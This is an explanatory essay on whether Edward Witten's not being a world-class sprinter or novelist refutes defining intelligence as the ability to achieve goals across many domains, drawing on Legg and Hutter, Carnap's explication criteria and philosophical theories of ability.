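# Does a mathematician who cannot sprint refute the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains?

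## The definition and where the sprinting objection came from

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists have proposed dozens since Alfred Binet published the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and artificial intelligence researchers have added more, because a test built for schoolchildren is little help in judging a robot or a chess program. One of the most widely used definitions of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. A domain is any field of activity with its own tasks and standards of success, such as mathematics, sprinting or novel-writing. This definition appeals to many people because it covers humans, animals and machines and doesn't specify how a mind works inside.

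In May 2026, a reader of an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejected the definition because the physicist Edward Witten is brilliant but is not a world-class sprinter. Whether this sprinting objection weakens the definition depends on what "ability", "goals" and "wide range" mean, and the history of those words can be traced.

### Where the wording comes from

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) gave the definition its standard form: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They wanted a measure that could apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and programs with no body. IQ was unsuitable because an IQ score only compares a person with other people.

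Legg and Hutter began by collecting existing definitions. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 71, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter themselves. They derived their own definition from ten, nearly all by psychologists. Binet wrote of judgement and of "adapting oneself to circumstances", W. F. Dearborn of the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", W. V. Bingham of solving new problems, and David Wechsler of dealing effectively with the environment.

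Legg and Hutter drew three features from these ten definitions. Intelligence belongs to an individual interacting with an external environment, problem or situation. It has to do with succeeding or profiting, and success presupposes a goal, though the ten definitions leave the choice of goal open. The stress on learning and adapting makes sense only if the individual does not fully know the environment beforehand, so intelligence must show itself across a range of environments. The fourteen-word definition follows from these three features together.

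This pedigree gives the definition less authority than it may seem to, and a good counterexample could still refute it. Legg and Hutter picked the ten because they thought the ten already shared a perspective, so the agreement is partly a product of the selection. The essayist Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, looks at the same collection of 70-odd definitions and reports that "no two quite agreed". Both descriptions are fair, because the wordings all differ, but some definitions from each group (dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers) mention adapting to an environment. Legg and Hutter themselves grant that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct, and they recommend theirs as concise, precise and general.

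Legg and Hutter's definition also drops a restriction found in many older ones, which confine intelligence to the mind. The psychologist D. K. Simonton speaks of "cognitive capacities", the American Psychological Association of overcoming obstacles "by taking thought", and a statement signed by 52 experts of "a very general mental capability". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Legg and Hutter explain the omission when they discuss the experts' statement, which lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. They argue that an agent lacking any of these would achieve fewer goals, so their definition already implies the list. They prefer to treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whatever they turn out to be. As a result, nothing in their wording excludes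 running 100 metres in under ten seconds as a goal.

Two psychologists in the collection had already taken positions on the questions that the Witten example raises. Cyril Burt wrote that in measuring intelligence "we try to rule out the effects of the child's zeal, interest, industry", so on his view a lack of interest in sprinting should have no bearing on how intelligent someone is. Robert Sternberg took nearly the opposite view. He defined what he calls successful intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life, and added that for some people this might be to become "a very good basketball player". His standard therefore depends on what a person wants, and sporting goals count.

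The word "ability" also leaves open how much time someone has to achieve a goal. A young child learns faster than an adult, but the adult can do more today, so which one counts as more intelligent depends on the time allowed. Legg and Hutter argue that solving a hard problem immediately is mostly a sign of experience, while solving it in the very long run may take hardly any intelligence, since blind trial and error would eventually work. They settle on something in between: adapting and learning as quickly as the problem allows. A person who has never trained for a race has not yet shown how quickly they can learn to sprint.

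### Agent, environment, action and reward

To express the definition mathematically, Legg and Hutter divide the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything that responds to them. The environment sends back observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

Legg and Hutter use reward because an experimenter can explain a goal in words to an adult, but not to a dog or most machines. They borrow the method from animal trainers. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, but what earns reward depends on the environment, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. In practice, this makes the goal part of the environment, so a tester only has to specify a new environment to set the agent a new task.

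Their illustration is the Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player, who is the agent, guesses how many heads will show: none, one or two. That guess is the action. The way the coins land is the observation. A player who guesses right keeps both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a player who guesses wrong gets nothing. The best guess depends on the coins:

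| Guess | Average winnings per round, fair coins | Average winnings per round, coins that land heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No heads | 25 cents | 4 cents |
| One head | 50 cents | 32 cents |
| Two heads | 25 cents | 64 cents |

An agent that always guesses one head plays the fair game perfectly, but with the biased coins it earns only half of what it could. A better agent counts the heads it has seen and changes its guess once the count looks lopsided (with two equally biased coins, guessing two heads pays best if each lands heads more than two times in three). The counting agent loses some money while it learns, but ends up doing well with either pair of coins. This is a small example of doing well in "a wide range of environments". Each pair of coins is a separate environment, so a domain such as mathematics would contain an enormous number of them.

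In the formal version, the agent is defined only as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far, and the environment only as a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The agent could be an algorithm or, in Legg and Hutter's example, a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Universal intelligence, which they write as Υ, is the agent's expected success summed over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more.

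Interest fits awkwardly into this definition. Legg and Hutter consider an agent that has no objective, or no desire to use its intelligence on the world around it. They allow that such an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say its intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence, and they set the case aside. It never arises in their mathematics, because every environment provides rewards and they stipulate that the agent's goal is to maximise them.

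People are not built like that. A man can stand at the start of a running track and not care about his time. Legg and Hutter recognize this problem, or at least a similar one. They write that humans interpret events as good or bad internally, as with the pain of touching something hot, and that a more accurate framework would have a goal system separate from the agent and the environment. For convenience, they treat that system as part of the environment. This simplification is reasonable for testing machines, but it leaves their framework with no separate place for interest, on which the Witten example depends.

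### Patel's conversation and the comment about Witten

By the time Patel used the definition, writers had loosened it, often by replacing "environments" with "domains". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, for instance, gives flexible responsiveness "across a wide range of domains" as part of the usual description of artificial general intelligence. Some writers had tightened other parts of the definition. *Defining Intelligence*, which tries to reconcile the vocabularies of psychology and computer science, proposes "maximal capacity for completing novel goals successfully", and adds that a person must do so through perceptual-cognitive processes and a machine through computational ones. This restores the restriction to mental work that Legg and Hutter had left out.

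People had also complained before that the definition was too broad. *playing taboo with intelligence*, a web essay from 2011, imagines a gift of ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. The recipient could achieve far more goals in far more environments, but nobody would say the money had made them smarter. The essay proposes dividing what an agent achieves by the resources it uses, which turns intelligence into "efficient cross-domain optimization". Legg and Hutter had already rejected a related amendment, which would write limited computing resources into the definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not rank it above the human just because its brain was smaller.

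The 2026 dispute started with a conversation that Patel (2026) recounts in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, which he published on his blog on 16 May. Someone asked him what intelligence is, and he answered, "the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains". The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes in the essay that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He goes on to argue that power rests mostly on authority and trust.

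Patel's version, unlike Legg and Hutter's, includes the word "your" before "goals". The goals therefore belong to the person, who may have none in a given domain, whereas in Legg and Hutter's framework the environment sets the task.

One of the essay's readers pointed to that gap in a comment. The reader had never accepted the definition because, in the reader's view, it implies that Edward Witten is not a world-class sprinter or novelist "simply because he hasn't had the interest" to set himself any goals in those fields. The reader found this obviously absurd and concluded that the definition is bad.

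Witten is a theoretical physicist and professor emeritus at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The institute's page *Edward Witten* describes his work as a unique combination of "mathematical power and physics insight". In 1990 he became the first physicist to receive the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (Joseph Howlett, *Edward Witten*, interview for *Scientific American*, 2026), so he can stand for "the mathematician" in the argument.

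The reader offered Witten as another example of what Patel had already conceded, but his case raises a different problem. Trump, Xi and Putin are meant to count against the definition because their success seems to exceed their intellect. The complaint about Witten is over how the definition would have to explain his being less successful than his intellect would suggest everywhere outside a few fields.

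### Two versions of the objection

The objection also circulates in a paraphrase that changes its content. In the reader's version, which this report calls the lack-of-interest version, the definition implies that Witten would be a world-class sprinter and novelist if he had cared to be. The definition would then be too generous, because it would attribute to a brilliant specialist abilities that he plainly lacks and put his lack of success in those fields down to motivation.

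In the paraphrase, or "unintelligence version", the definition implies that a specialist is unintelligent in any field that does not interest them. Witten has written no celebrated novels, so he would count as unintelligent at writing novels. The alleged fault is that the definition is too strict, because it would deny ability to someone who may never have tried.

The versions differ over what an ability is. In the lack-of-interest version, Witten has an ability whether or not he ever uses it, while in the unintelligence version he has it only where he has achieved something with it, which equates ability with achievement. A second reader of Patel's essay objected specifically to this, writing "Intelligence is a capability, not an outcome". This reader wanted to remove goals from the definition and proposed defining intelligence as how well someone can predict future outcomes from past experience.

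## The case that the example refutes the definition

On its own, each version of the sprinting objection is easy to escape. To the complaint that the definition makes Witten unintelligent at novel-writing, a defender can reply that people have abilities they never use. To the complaint that it makes him a potential Olympic sprinter, a defender can reply that only real accomplishments count. Nobody can give both replies, though, because they depend on opposite meanings of "ability". The objection is therefore strongest as a dilemma:

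1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains.
2. Sprinting and novel-writing are domains.
3. Witten is supremely intelligent.
4. Witten is not a world-class sprinter or novelist, and (the objection supposes) he has never tried to become one.
5. A person's ability in a domain is either what they have achieved there or what they would achieve there if they wanted to and tried.
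6. If ability is achievement, Witten has almost no ability in sprinting or novel-writing, so he loses intelligence merely because those fields never interested him. That is absurd.
7. If ability is what he would achieve by trying, then Witten, being supremely intelligent, would have been a world-class sprinter and novelist if he had wanted to. That is also absurd.
8. The definition has an absurd consequence on either meaning of "ability", so it is wrong.

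The first four steps are hard to dispute. Legg and Hutter's wording puts no limit on what can be a domain, and Sternberg's basketball player shows that at least one psychologist wanted sport to count. Step 5 ignores some other theories of ability, but the complaints about Witten rely on the two it mentions. The argument therefore depends on whether the consequences in steps 6 and 7 follow, and whether they are absurd.

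### If ability means achievement

If ability means achievement, the definition mixes intelligence with motivation. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses Stanford University's marshmallow experiment to illustrate this. Children in the experiment could get more marshmallows by agreeing to wait, and people tend to regard waiting as the more intelligent choice. But a child who doesn't like marshmallows may behave differently, and Chen concludes that nobody can compare intelligence fairly when the same reward motivates people to different degrees. Chen is criticising the definition of intelligence as maximising reward, but the same problem affects any definition that measures intelligence by results. For example, a mathematician's slow time over 100 metres reveals little about their ability if they don't care how fast they run.

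Motivation also separates intelligence from achievement in ordinary life. Some people do very well on formal tests but seldom use that capacity day to day. *Defining Intelligence* cites a correlation of only about 0.45 between overall intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity, so differences in intelligence account for about a fifth of the differences in engagement. The paper faults Legg and Hutter for not stating explicitly that intelligence is a maximal capacity, meaning the best a person can do rather than what they usually do.

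Patel's definition refers to "your goals", so Witten doesn't seem to fail it by missing goals he never had. But by that standard, a person whose goals are all easy would rate as highly as a genius. People with many interests would also rate higher on "a wide range of domains", so Witten would count as less intelligent for being single-minded.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition takes an agent's goals as given and leaves out how the agent comes to have them. In their view, general intelligence starts before any problem-solving, "in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved". If they are right, Witten's choice of physics over sprinting was itself an exercise of his intelligence, so it would be strange to count it against him.

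The absurdity in step 6 is therefore genuine, and a defender of the definition has to deny that ability means achievement.

### If ability means what he would achieve by trying

The conditional reading, on which having an ability means that one would succeed if one wanted to and tried, fares better because step 7 has a gap. If Witten is supremely intelligent, the definition implies that he has a supreme ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. It doesn't follow that sprinting is one of them, just as someone can speak a wide range of languages without speaking Finnish. The argument needs a premise that the reader of Patel's essay never stated, that anyone who is supremely intelligent has supreme ability in *every* domain, whereas the definition refers only to "a wide range".

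The hidden premise also sets a very high standard. "World-class" is a ranking, so only a few people in any field can reach it, however able the rest are. The definition does not imply that a very intelligent person would outrank nearly everybody at any particular activity. Without the hidden premise, the definition is compatible with Witten being slow however hard he trains.

The argument against the definition can also be made without that premise, by comparing two people. Suppose Witten had a twin with exactly the same mind and the legs of an Olympic champion. The twin could win races Witten could not, and would do at least as well at everything else. Taken literally, the definition makes the twin more intelligent, if only by a little. Most people would say the two are equally intelligent and the twin is faster.

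Chen gives a more extreme version of this case. An ordinary person sitting in a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision has an advantage in any problem over the same person without the robot. Yet their intelligence should be the same, because the same person is in control. Chen uses the case against the definition of intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems. It works equally well against the goal-achievement definition, because the robot puts more goals within reach. The case resembles the imagined gift of ten billion dollars from Bill Gates, but money is plainly outside the person, whereas a sprinter's legs are part of the sprinter. *Defining Intelligence* criticises Legg and Hutter for not specifying the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour. That omission is a likely source of the trouble, because without a mechanism the definition can't distinguish achieving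 a goal by thinking from achieving it by running fast.

If a defender says "a wide range" of domains rather than "every domain", a critic can still ask how wide the range has to be. Chen discusses this as the "narrow and general dilemma" in AI research. The programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best human players at chess and Go but could do nothing else, and it is unclear whether an agent that excels at one problem is more or less intelligent than one that does well at many. Witten is much less narrow than a chess program, since physics and mathematics contain a huge variety of problems. But if the range also includes cooking, sales and carpentry, a capable all-rounder might count as more intelligent than him, and people who regard Witten as one of the most intelligent people alive would find that hard to accept. Whether the all-rounder would rank higher depends on how the definition combines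 different domains into one total, which the informal wording doesn't specify.

### Why sprinting and novel-writing need separate answers

Running 100 metres at world-class speed depends mostly on the body, while writing a good novel depends mostly on the mind. The reader's comment treats the two examples as making the same point, but a reply that answers one may not answer the other.

| Reply | Sprinting | Novel-writing |
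|---|---|---|
| Witten could have done it if he had cared | Very hard to believe | Possible, though nobody knows |
| Physical feats don't count towards intelligence | Removes the example | Has no effect on the example |
| One weak domain makes little difference | Works if sprinting is just one domain among many | Works only if weakness at novels isn't a sign of weakness at many other mental tasks |

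The word "absurd" also means something different in each case. With sprinting, it seems absurd that leg speed should have anything to do with intelligence. A great novel, however, is evidence of an exceptional mind, and planning, reasoning and grasping complex ideas, all of which appear in the statement by 52 experts, are useful for writing one. With novels, it seems absurd that a great physicist lacks only the interest to write great fiction. That may well be false, but it is a claim about how talents are distributed, which evidence could support or undermine, whereas no evidence could show that fast legs are a form of intelligence.

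Combining the two examples makes the objection look stronger than it is. Sprinting makes the conclusion sound ridiculous, and novel-writing makes the objection hard to dismiss as a quibble about bodies. Taken separately, the sprinting example suggests that the definition counts the wrong kind of thing, while the novel-writing example suggests, at most, that some people expect intelligence to be more general than it is.

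### What a counterexample can do to a definition

A definition's purpose determines whether a bad consequence refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several purposes, three of which matter here.

A descriptive definition reports what a word already means, so a mismatch with ordinary usage is an objection to it. The definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. Defining George Washington as "the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, since somebody else could have been the first president.

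By this standard, Witten alone is a weak counterexample, because on the conditional reading he can be highly intelligent under both the definition and ordinary usage. The twin with faster legs is a stronger one, because he is a possible person who is more intelligent than Witten under the definition but not in ordinary usage. One possible case is enough to make a definition intensionally inadequate. This case is also fairly realistic, since real people with similar minds run at different speeds. A defender of the definition can't easily appeal to a specialist meaning of "intelligence", because according to *Defining Intelligence*, expert definitions generally agree with what laypeople mean by the word.

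Philosophers disagree about how much a single counterexample should count. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, discusses the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Most philosophers gave it up because of Gettier cases, in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, as when a person reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Weatherson argues that the theory might be true anyway. He points out that ethicists rarely abandon utilitarianism just because it sometimes recommends an action that feels wrong, and he thinks a theory should do well on balance at four tests:

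- It should agree with most intuitions about cases.
- It should not have too many unacceptable theoretical consequences.
- It should pick out something theoretically important, in terms that are themselves theoretically important.
- It should be simple.

Weatherson thinks counterexamples carry less weight when the intuition behind them is weak, when the case is obscure or fantastic, or when there is a good explanation of why people have the mistaken intuition. The novel-writing example meets some of these conditions. Few people have a firm view of what sort of novelist Witten might have become, and the popular contrast between scientific and literary minds could explain why the idea of him as a novelist sounds so odd.

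Weatherson's defence of the old theory of knowledge is much less help against the sprinting example. The intuition that speed is not intelligence is strong, and it concerns everyday life. Weatherson also argues that respecting the Gettier intuitions would mean replacing a simple theory with a complicated and idiosyncratic one. Respecting the intuition about sprinting would take a far smaller change, since McCarthy's restriction to "the computational part" of the ability adds only a few words.

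At the other extreme, a stipulative definition gives a word a meaning without claiming to match earlier usage. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "raimex", a word invented to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can produce a raimex that isn't rational. If Legg and Hutter had coined a new word for the ability to achieve goals in many environments, Witten's twin would have more of it, and the example would not count against the definition.

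But Legg and Hutter didn't want that protection. They require any test or definition to capture intelligence "and not some related quantity". They also accept that an equation isn't enough, and that they have to argue it describes intelligence in a sense reasonable for machines. They call their sentence an "informal working definition" and invite readers to compare it with the ten definitions behind it.

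This puts their definition in between, among what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explications. An explication replaces a vague concept with a more exact one, keeping the central uses of the old word but possibly departing from the rest. In a standard example, mathematicians need ordered pairs, in which (3, 5) differs from (5, 3), and set theorists define the pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This preserves the one fact that matters, that two pairs are identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match. It also implies that x is a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary idea of a pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that mismatch is not an objection, because the definition still serves its purpose.

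In a well-known counterexample, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Most people feel that such a machine would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" how an agent succeeds, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems in a wide variety of environments. They could say the same about an agent that achieves its goals by running.

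Patel is in a weaker position. He conceded the point about Trump instead of replying that he was using "intelligence" in a technical sense. He was therefore treating his definition as a description of what people mean by the word, and the comparison between Witten and the faster twin is a good reason to reject it as a description.

### Carnap's four criteria

One awkward case can't refute an explication, but an explication can still be a poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, explains that Carnap thought a concept has no single correct explication, only ones that suit a given purpose better or worse. He suggested judging explications by their similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen, following the AI researcher Pei Wang, applies these four criteria to intelligence and adds that a satisfactory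 definition must not be seriously deficient in any of them.

Chen assesses Legg and Hutter's definition alongside Wang's, which describes intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The last column of the table shows what the Witten example adds.

| Criterion | Requirement | Chen's assessment | Damage from the Witten example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The new concept can replace the old one in most of its uses | Too broad, since it could include bacteria, viruses and tardigrades | Moderate: fast legs are another unwanted inclusion |
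| Exactness | The wording is unambiguous and means the same for humans and machines | Can be high, if testers measure how far an agent's skill extends to new tasks | Serious for the informal wording: "ability" has two meanings and "wide" has no limit |
| Fruitfulness | The concept leads to laws, predictions and practical tests | Weakened, because nobody can test every environment | Slight: physical tasks lengthen a list that was already endless |
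| Simplicity | The definition is no more complicated than it needs to be | Very good | None, unless a repair makes it longer |

The criterion of similarity matters most for the sprinting example, and Chen illustrates it by imagining a definition of intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. That definition might be exact, fruitful and simple, but it would still be bad, because being intelligent doesn't usually mean running fast. This failure is much worse than any in Legg and Hutter's definition, where sprinting is one goal among countless others. Carnap required only that the new concept work in most cases where people used the old one, and allowed "considerable differences" in the rest. Running speed doesn't come up in most comparisons of people's intelligence.

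Those differences are supposed to bring some benefit, however. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered whales. Biologists excluded whales because the narrower concept was more useful for research. Legg and Hutter gained something by not listing mental capacities, since such a list might suit humans but not machines. It is much less clear that they gained anything by letting leg speed count. If a narrower wording would be just as useful for comparing humans, animals and machines, the mismatch over sprinting is a drawback with no benefit to offset it.

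Chen considers narrowing the definition to count only successes that result from an individual's beliefs and desires. This would exclude the tardigrade, which survives freezing without wanting anything, but not the sprinter, who wants to win and believes that training will help. Chen rejects the change because it would make the definition less exact and harder to test. Excluding sprinting would require a change that addresses the body's role in success, and such a change would not affect how the definition treats novel-writing.

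Carnap also noticed, as Chen recounts, that scholars kept attacking one another's definitions of probability while using the word for different things. Some meant how strongly evidence supports a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. Carnap thought no single broader concept could cover both. The dispute over Witten may partly have the same cause. By "intelligence", people who find the sprinting example decisive seem to mean the quality of someone's thinking, while Legg and Hutter mean how well an agent does across many situations, whatever makes it succeed.

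Separating the two meanings doesn't remove the objection. The philosopher Peter Strawson complained that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one is "to change the subject". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears under a more precise concept was never a real one. That answer is fairly convincing for the question of whether Witten "could have been" a sprinter, which depends on an ambiguity in the word "ability". It is less convincing for Witten and his faster twin, because nothing about that case is vague. The two men think equally well, but the definition ranks them differently because one runs faster.

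## The reply that ability is not the same as achievement

Defenders of the definition have an obvious answer to the charge that it makes Witten unintelligent outside physics. The definition refers to ability, and people keep abilities they aren't using. A concert pianist who spends August at the beach can still play in September. If Witten has written no novels and run no races only because he never wanted to, that is no evidence of whether he could, and his lack of interest doesn't lower his intelligence under the definition.

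This reply works against anyone who equates ability with achievement, but its defender must then explain what an ability is when nobody is using it. Philosophers have found that surprisingly hard to do, and several of their best-known examples are about sport.

### Plato's slow runner

In Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, Socrates asks the sophist Hippias whether people who do wrong on purpose are better or worse than those who do it unintentionally. He starts with a race. Hippias agrees that running slowly is running badly, but also that a man who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't help it. He takes the same view of a wrestler who lets himself be thrown, a singer who deliberately goes out of tune and an archer who chooses to miss.

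A poor result is therefore evidence of poor ability only if the person was trying to do well. This supports the defender, because Witten's lack of a sprinting record reveals no more about his ability than a slow time reveals about that of a runner who was holding back.

It doesn't follow that Witten can sprint. Plato's deliberate loser could have won the same race on the same day, whereas Witten, who is in his seventies, could not win it however much he wanted to. The sprinting objection is also about someone who is slow today because he never trained but might have been fast if he had started as a boy, and Plato's example doesn't cover that case.

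At the end of the dialogue, Socrates extends the argument to justice and concludes that whoever does wrong on purpose must be the good man. Hippias can't accept this, and Socrates admits that he can't either. A natural explanation is that being just, unlike being a good runner, includes wanting the right things. The defender assumes that intelligence is like running in this respect. Burt, who wanted to exclude a child's zeal and interest when measuring intelligence, would have agreed, but Weinbaum and Veitas would not, because they count the choice of problems as part of intelligence.

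### What would happen if he tried

In his *Ethics* (1912), the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but certainly could not have run two miles in five minutes. He had done neither, yet there was a real difference between the two. Moore suggested that "I could have" often just means "I should have, if I had chosen", although he wasn't certain of it.

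Later philosophers mostly replaced choosing with trying. On the resulting theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls the conditional analysis, a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This makes the conditional reading of the definition more exact. The theory gives the right answer about a great many ordinary actions, and the article adds that anyone who rejects it has to explain why it comes so close to the truth.

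For Witten, the answer depends on how much "trying" includes:

| What "trying" includes | Would he become a world-class sprinter? | Would he become a celebrated novelist? |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting today | No | Almost certainly not |
| Several years of practice, starting today | No, at his age | Nobody knows |
| A serious interest since childhood | Very unlikely | Possible, but nobody knows |

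The bottom row matters most, because the reader of Patel's essay was complaining about a lifelong lack of interest. On the conditional reading, the answer about sprinting is still no, since success on the track depends on Witten's body as well as his mind. His limit is like the one in Moore's example of ships, some of which can steam at 20 knots while others can't do more than 15, whatever the crew decides. The faster twin is still a problem for the defender, but the potential Olympic champion is not.

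### When interest creates the ability

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, replied to Moore's suggestion in *Ifs and Cans* (1956). He argued that "could have" has two uses that look identical in English but would take different verb forms in Latin. In "I could have ruined you this morning, if I had chosen", the speaker was able to ruin the other person, and choosing would only have settled whether he did it. In "I could have ruined you this morning, if I had had one more vote", the speaker lacked the ability because he was one vote short.

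A lack of interest can leave an ability unused or keep it from developing. An established novelist who doesn't feel like writing this year still has the ability to write a good novel. Someone who has never cared about fiction probably doesn't, because novelists develop that ability partly through years of reading and unsuccessful drafts, which a person without the interest never goes through.

So under this definition, a lack of interest can make a person much less intelligent if it kept them from acquiring an ability, though not if they already have the ability. If Witten can't write a good novel today because he spent his life on physics, he lacks an ability and is less intelligent by the definition. This is very close to the consequence that the defender was trying to avoid.

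One reply is to count the ability to acquire abilities. The psychologist H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Legg and Hutter present this as typical of definitions that stress a person's potential to develop. They also describe "dynamic" tests, in which the tester acts as a teacher, gives feedback after each problem and observes how the person adapts. An ordinary test might classify someone as unintelligent merely because they had little education, which a dynamic test is meant to avoid.

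In principle, a tester could assess Witten's capacity to learn to write novels by setting him writing exercises, having an editor criticise them and seeing how quickly he improved. His progress would be some evidence about his mind, whereas his progress in sprinting would mostly show how his muscles respond to training. Testing the capacity to acquire an ability, rather than the ability itself, therefore gives a sensible answer about novels but does little to resolve the sprinting example.

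### Missed putts and general abilities

In a footnote about golf, Austin raised another objection to analysing abilities as what would happen if one tried. He misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself, because he could have holed it. He did try, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. He means that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, not on a smoother green. Further putts might confirm that he was right about his ability. In Austin's view, we ordinarily think of an ability as "inherently liable not to produce success" on occasion, possibly for no reason at all. He conceded that a modern belief in scientific explanation conflicts with this idea, because if something caused the miss, perhaps he couldn't have holed it after all.

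Philosophers often deal with such cases by distinguishing general abilities from specific ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she loses the specific ability but keeps the general one. A supporter of the conditional analysis can then say that the analysis applies only to specific abilities. The golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt, but he had the general ability to hole putts like it.

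Any sensible definition of intelligence must refer to general abilities, because Witten doesn't become less intelligent when he falls asleep. But distinguishing general from specific abilities doesn't help with sprinting, since he has neither the general nor the specific ability to run at world-class speed. It also doesn't show that he has a general ability to write novels, whereas the tennis player has a general ability to serve because she has trained and hit many serves.

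Austin's dispute with another philosopher, P. H. Nowell-Smith, shows how we can tell that someone had an ability he didn't use. Nowell-Smith imagined a man who read *Persuasion* in bed last night. The man could have read *Emma*, but he could not have read *Werther*, because he doesn't know German. To show that he could have read *Emma*, we would point out that he has managed similar books often enough to rule out a fluke, and that nothing prevented him last night (there was a copy in the house, for instance). Austin replied that this evidence proves only what the man could have done. To know what he would have done, we would also need to know about his character and motives.

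If Witten has never tried to write fiction, as the objection supposes, we have no similar work of his from which to judge whether he could. He may have the ability and never have used it, or he may lack it. His work in physics is some evidence of what he could do in other fields, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely success in one intellectual field goes with success in others.

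The philosopher Romy Jaster proposed a theory of abilities in 2020 that handles the golfer better. In the encyclopedia's simplified version, someone has the ability to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. A good golfer sinks nearly all short putts, so missing one doesn't mean they lack the ability.

This theory suits the goal-achievement definition, because Legg and Hutter also disregard single outcomes. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" The player gets a note only by answering yes. An intelligent player will be saying yes every time by the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck"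 and conclude that intelligence lies in taking the actions one would expect to succeed, whether or not they do.

Jaster's theory replaces the uncertainty over what counts as trying with uncertainty over which possible situations are relevant. If they include lives in which Witten took up writing at the age of eight, he may have had the ability to become a novelist. If they include only situations like his present one, he probably doesn't have it.

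### The man who could not touch the red sweets

Austin's golfer is able to make the putt but misses when he tries. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described the reverse case in 1968, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Lehrer imagines that someone offers him a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, since nothing is holding back his hand. But he can't choose to, so he is "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional analysis wrongly implies that he is able to.

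This makes no difference to Witten's sprinting, because he wouldn't succeed even if he tried, but it does matter for the novel. Suppose he would have written great novels had he given fiction the years he gave to physics. He may have liked fiction well enough but preferred physics, or invented characters may have bored him so much that he could never have kept going. In the second case he resembles Lehrer's man, and it would be fair to say that he could not have been a novelist. The remark by the reader of Patel's essay that Witten hadn't had the interest fits both cases.

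A large enough payment will overcome an ordinary lack of interest but may not overcome a pathological aversion, which gives a rough way to tell them apart. The test is imperfect for writing a novel, because money can more easily get someone to spend long hours at a desk than make them fascinated by the work.

Lehrer's example is a serious problem for a theory of ability, but a less serious one for a definition of intelligence. Depression might prevent a mathematician from starting work, even though she would reason as well as ever if she could start. She would then be unable, in the ordinary sense, to prove theorems for the moment, but few people would say she had become less intelligent. When we judge her intelligence, we seem to care about what she would do if she tried, not whether she can bring herself to try.

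This suggests that the defender could improve the definition by replacing the word "ability" with what someone would achieve if they tried. The encyclopedia mentions a related proposal, which separates psychological from non-psychological ability and applies the conditional analysis only to the non-psychological kind. The objection given there is that our ordinary notion of ability includes both. That is a good objection to a theory of what "able" means, but a person defining intelligence doesn't need such a theory.

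Philosophers have tried to repair the conditional analysis in other ways. Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that someone can do a thing if they have a "practically available" action and would do the thing if they tried that action. Taking a sweet would presumably not be available to Lehrer's man, but the proposal doesn't explain what makes an action available. The "new dispositionalists" compare abilities to properties such as fragility. A glass packed in polystyrene is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if struck. On their view, having an ability means being disposed to succeed when one tries. Vetter and Jaster argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that this theory inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

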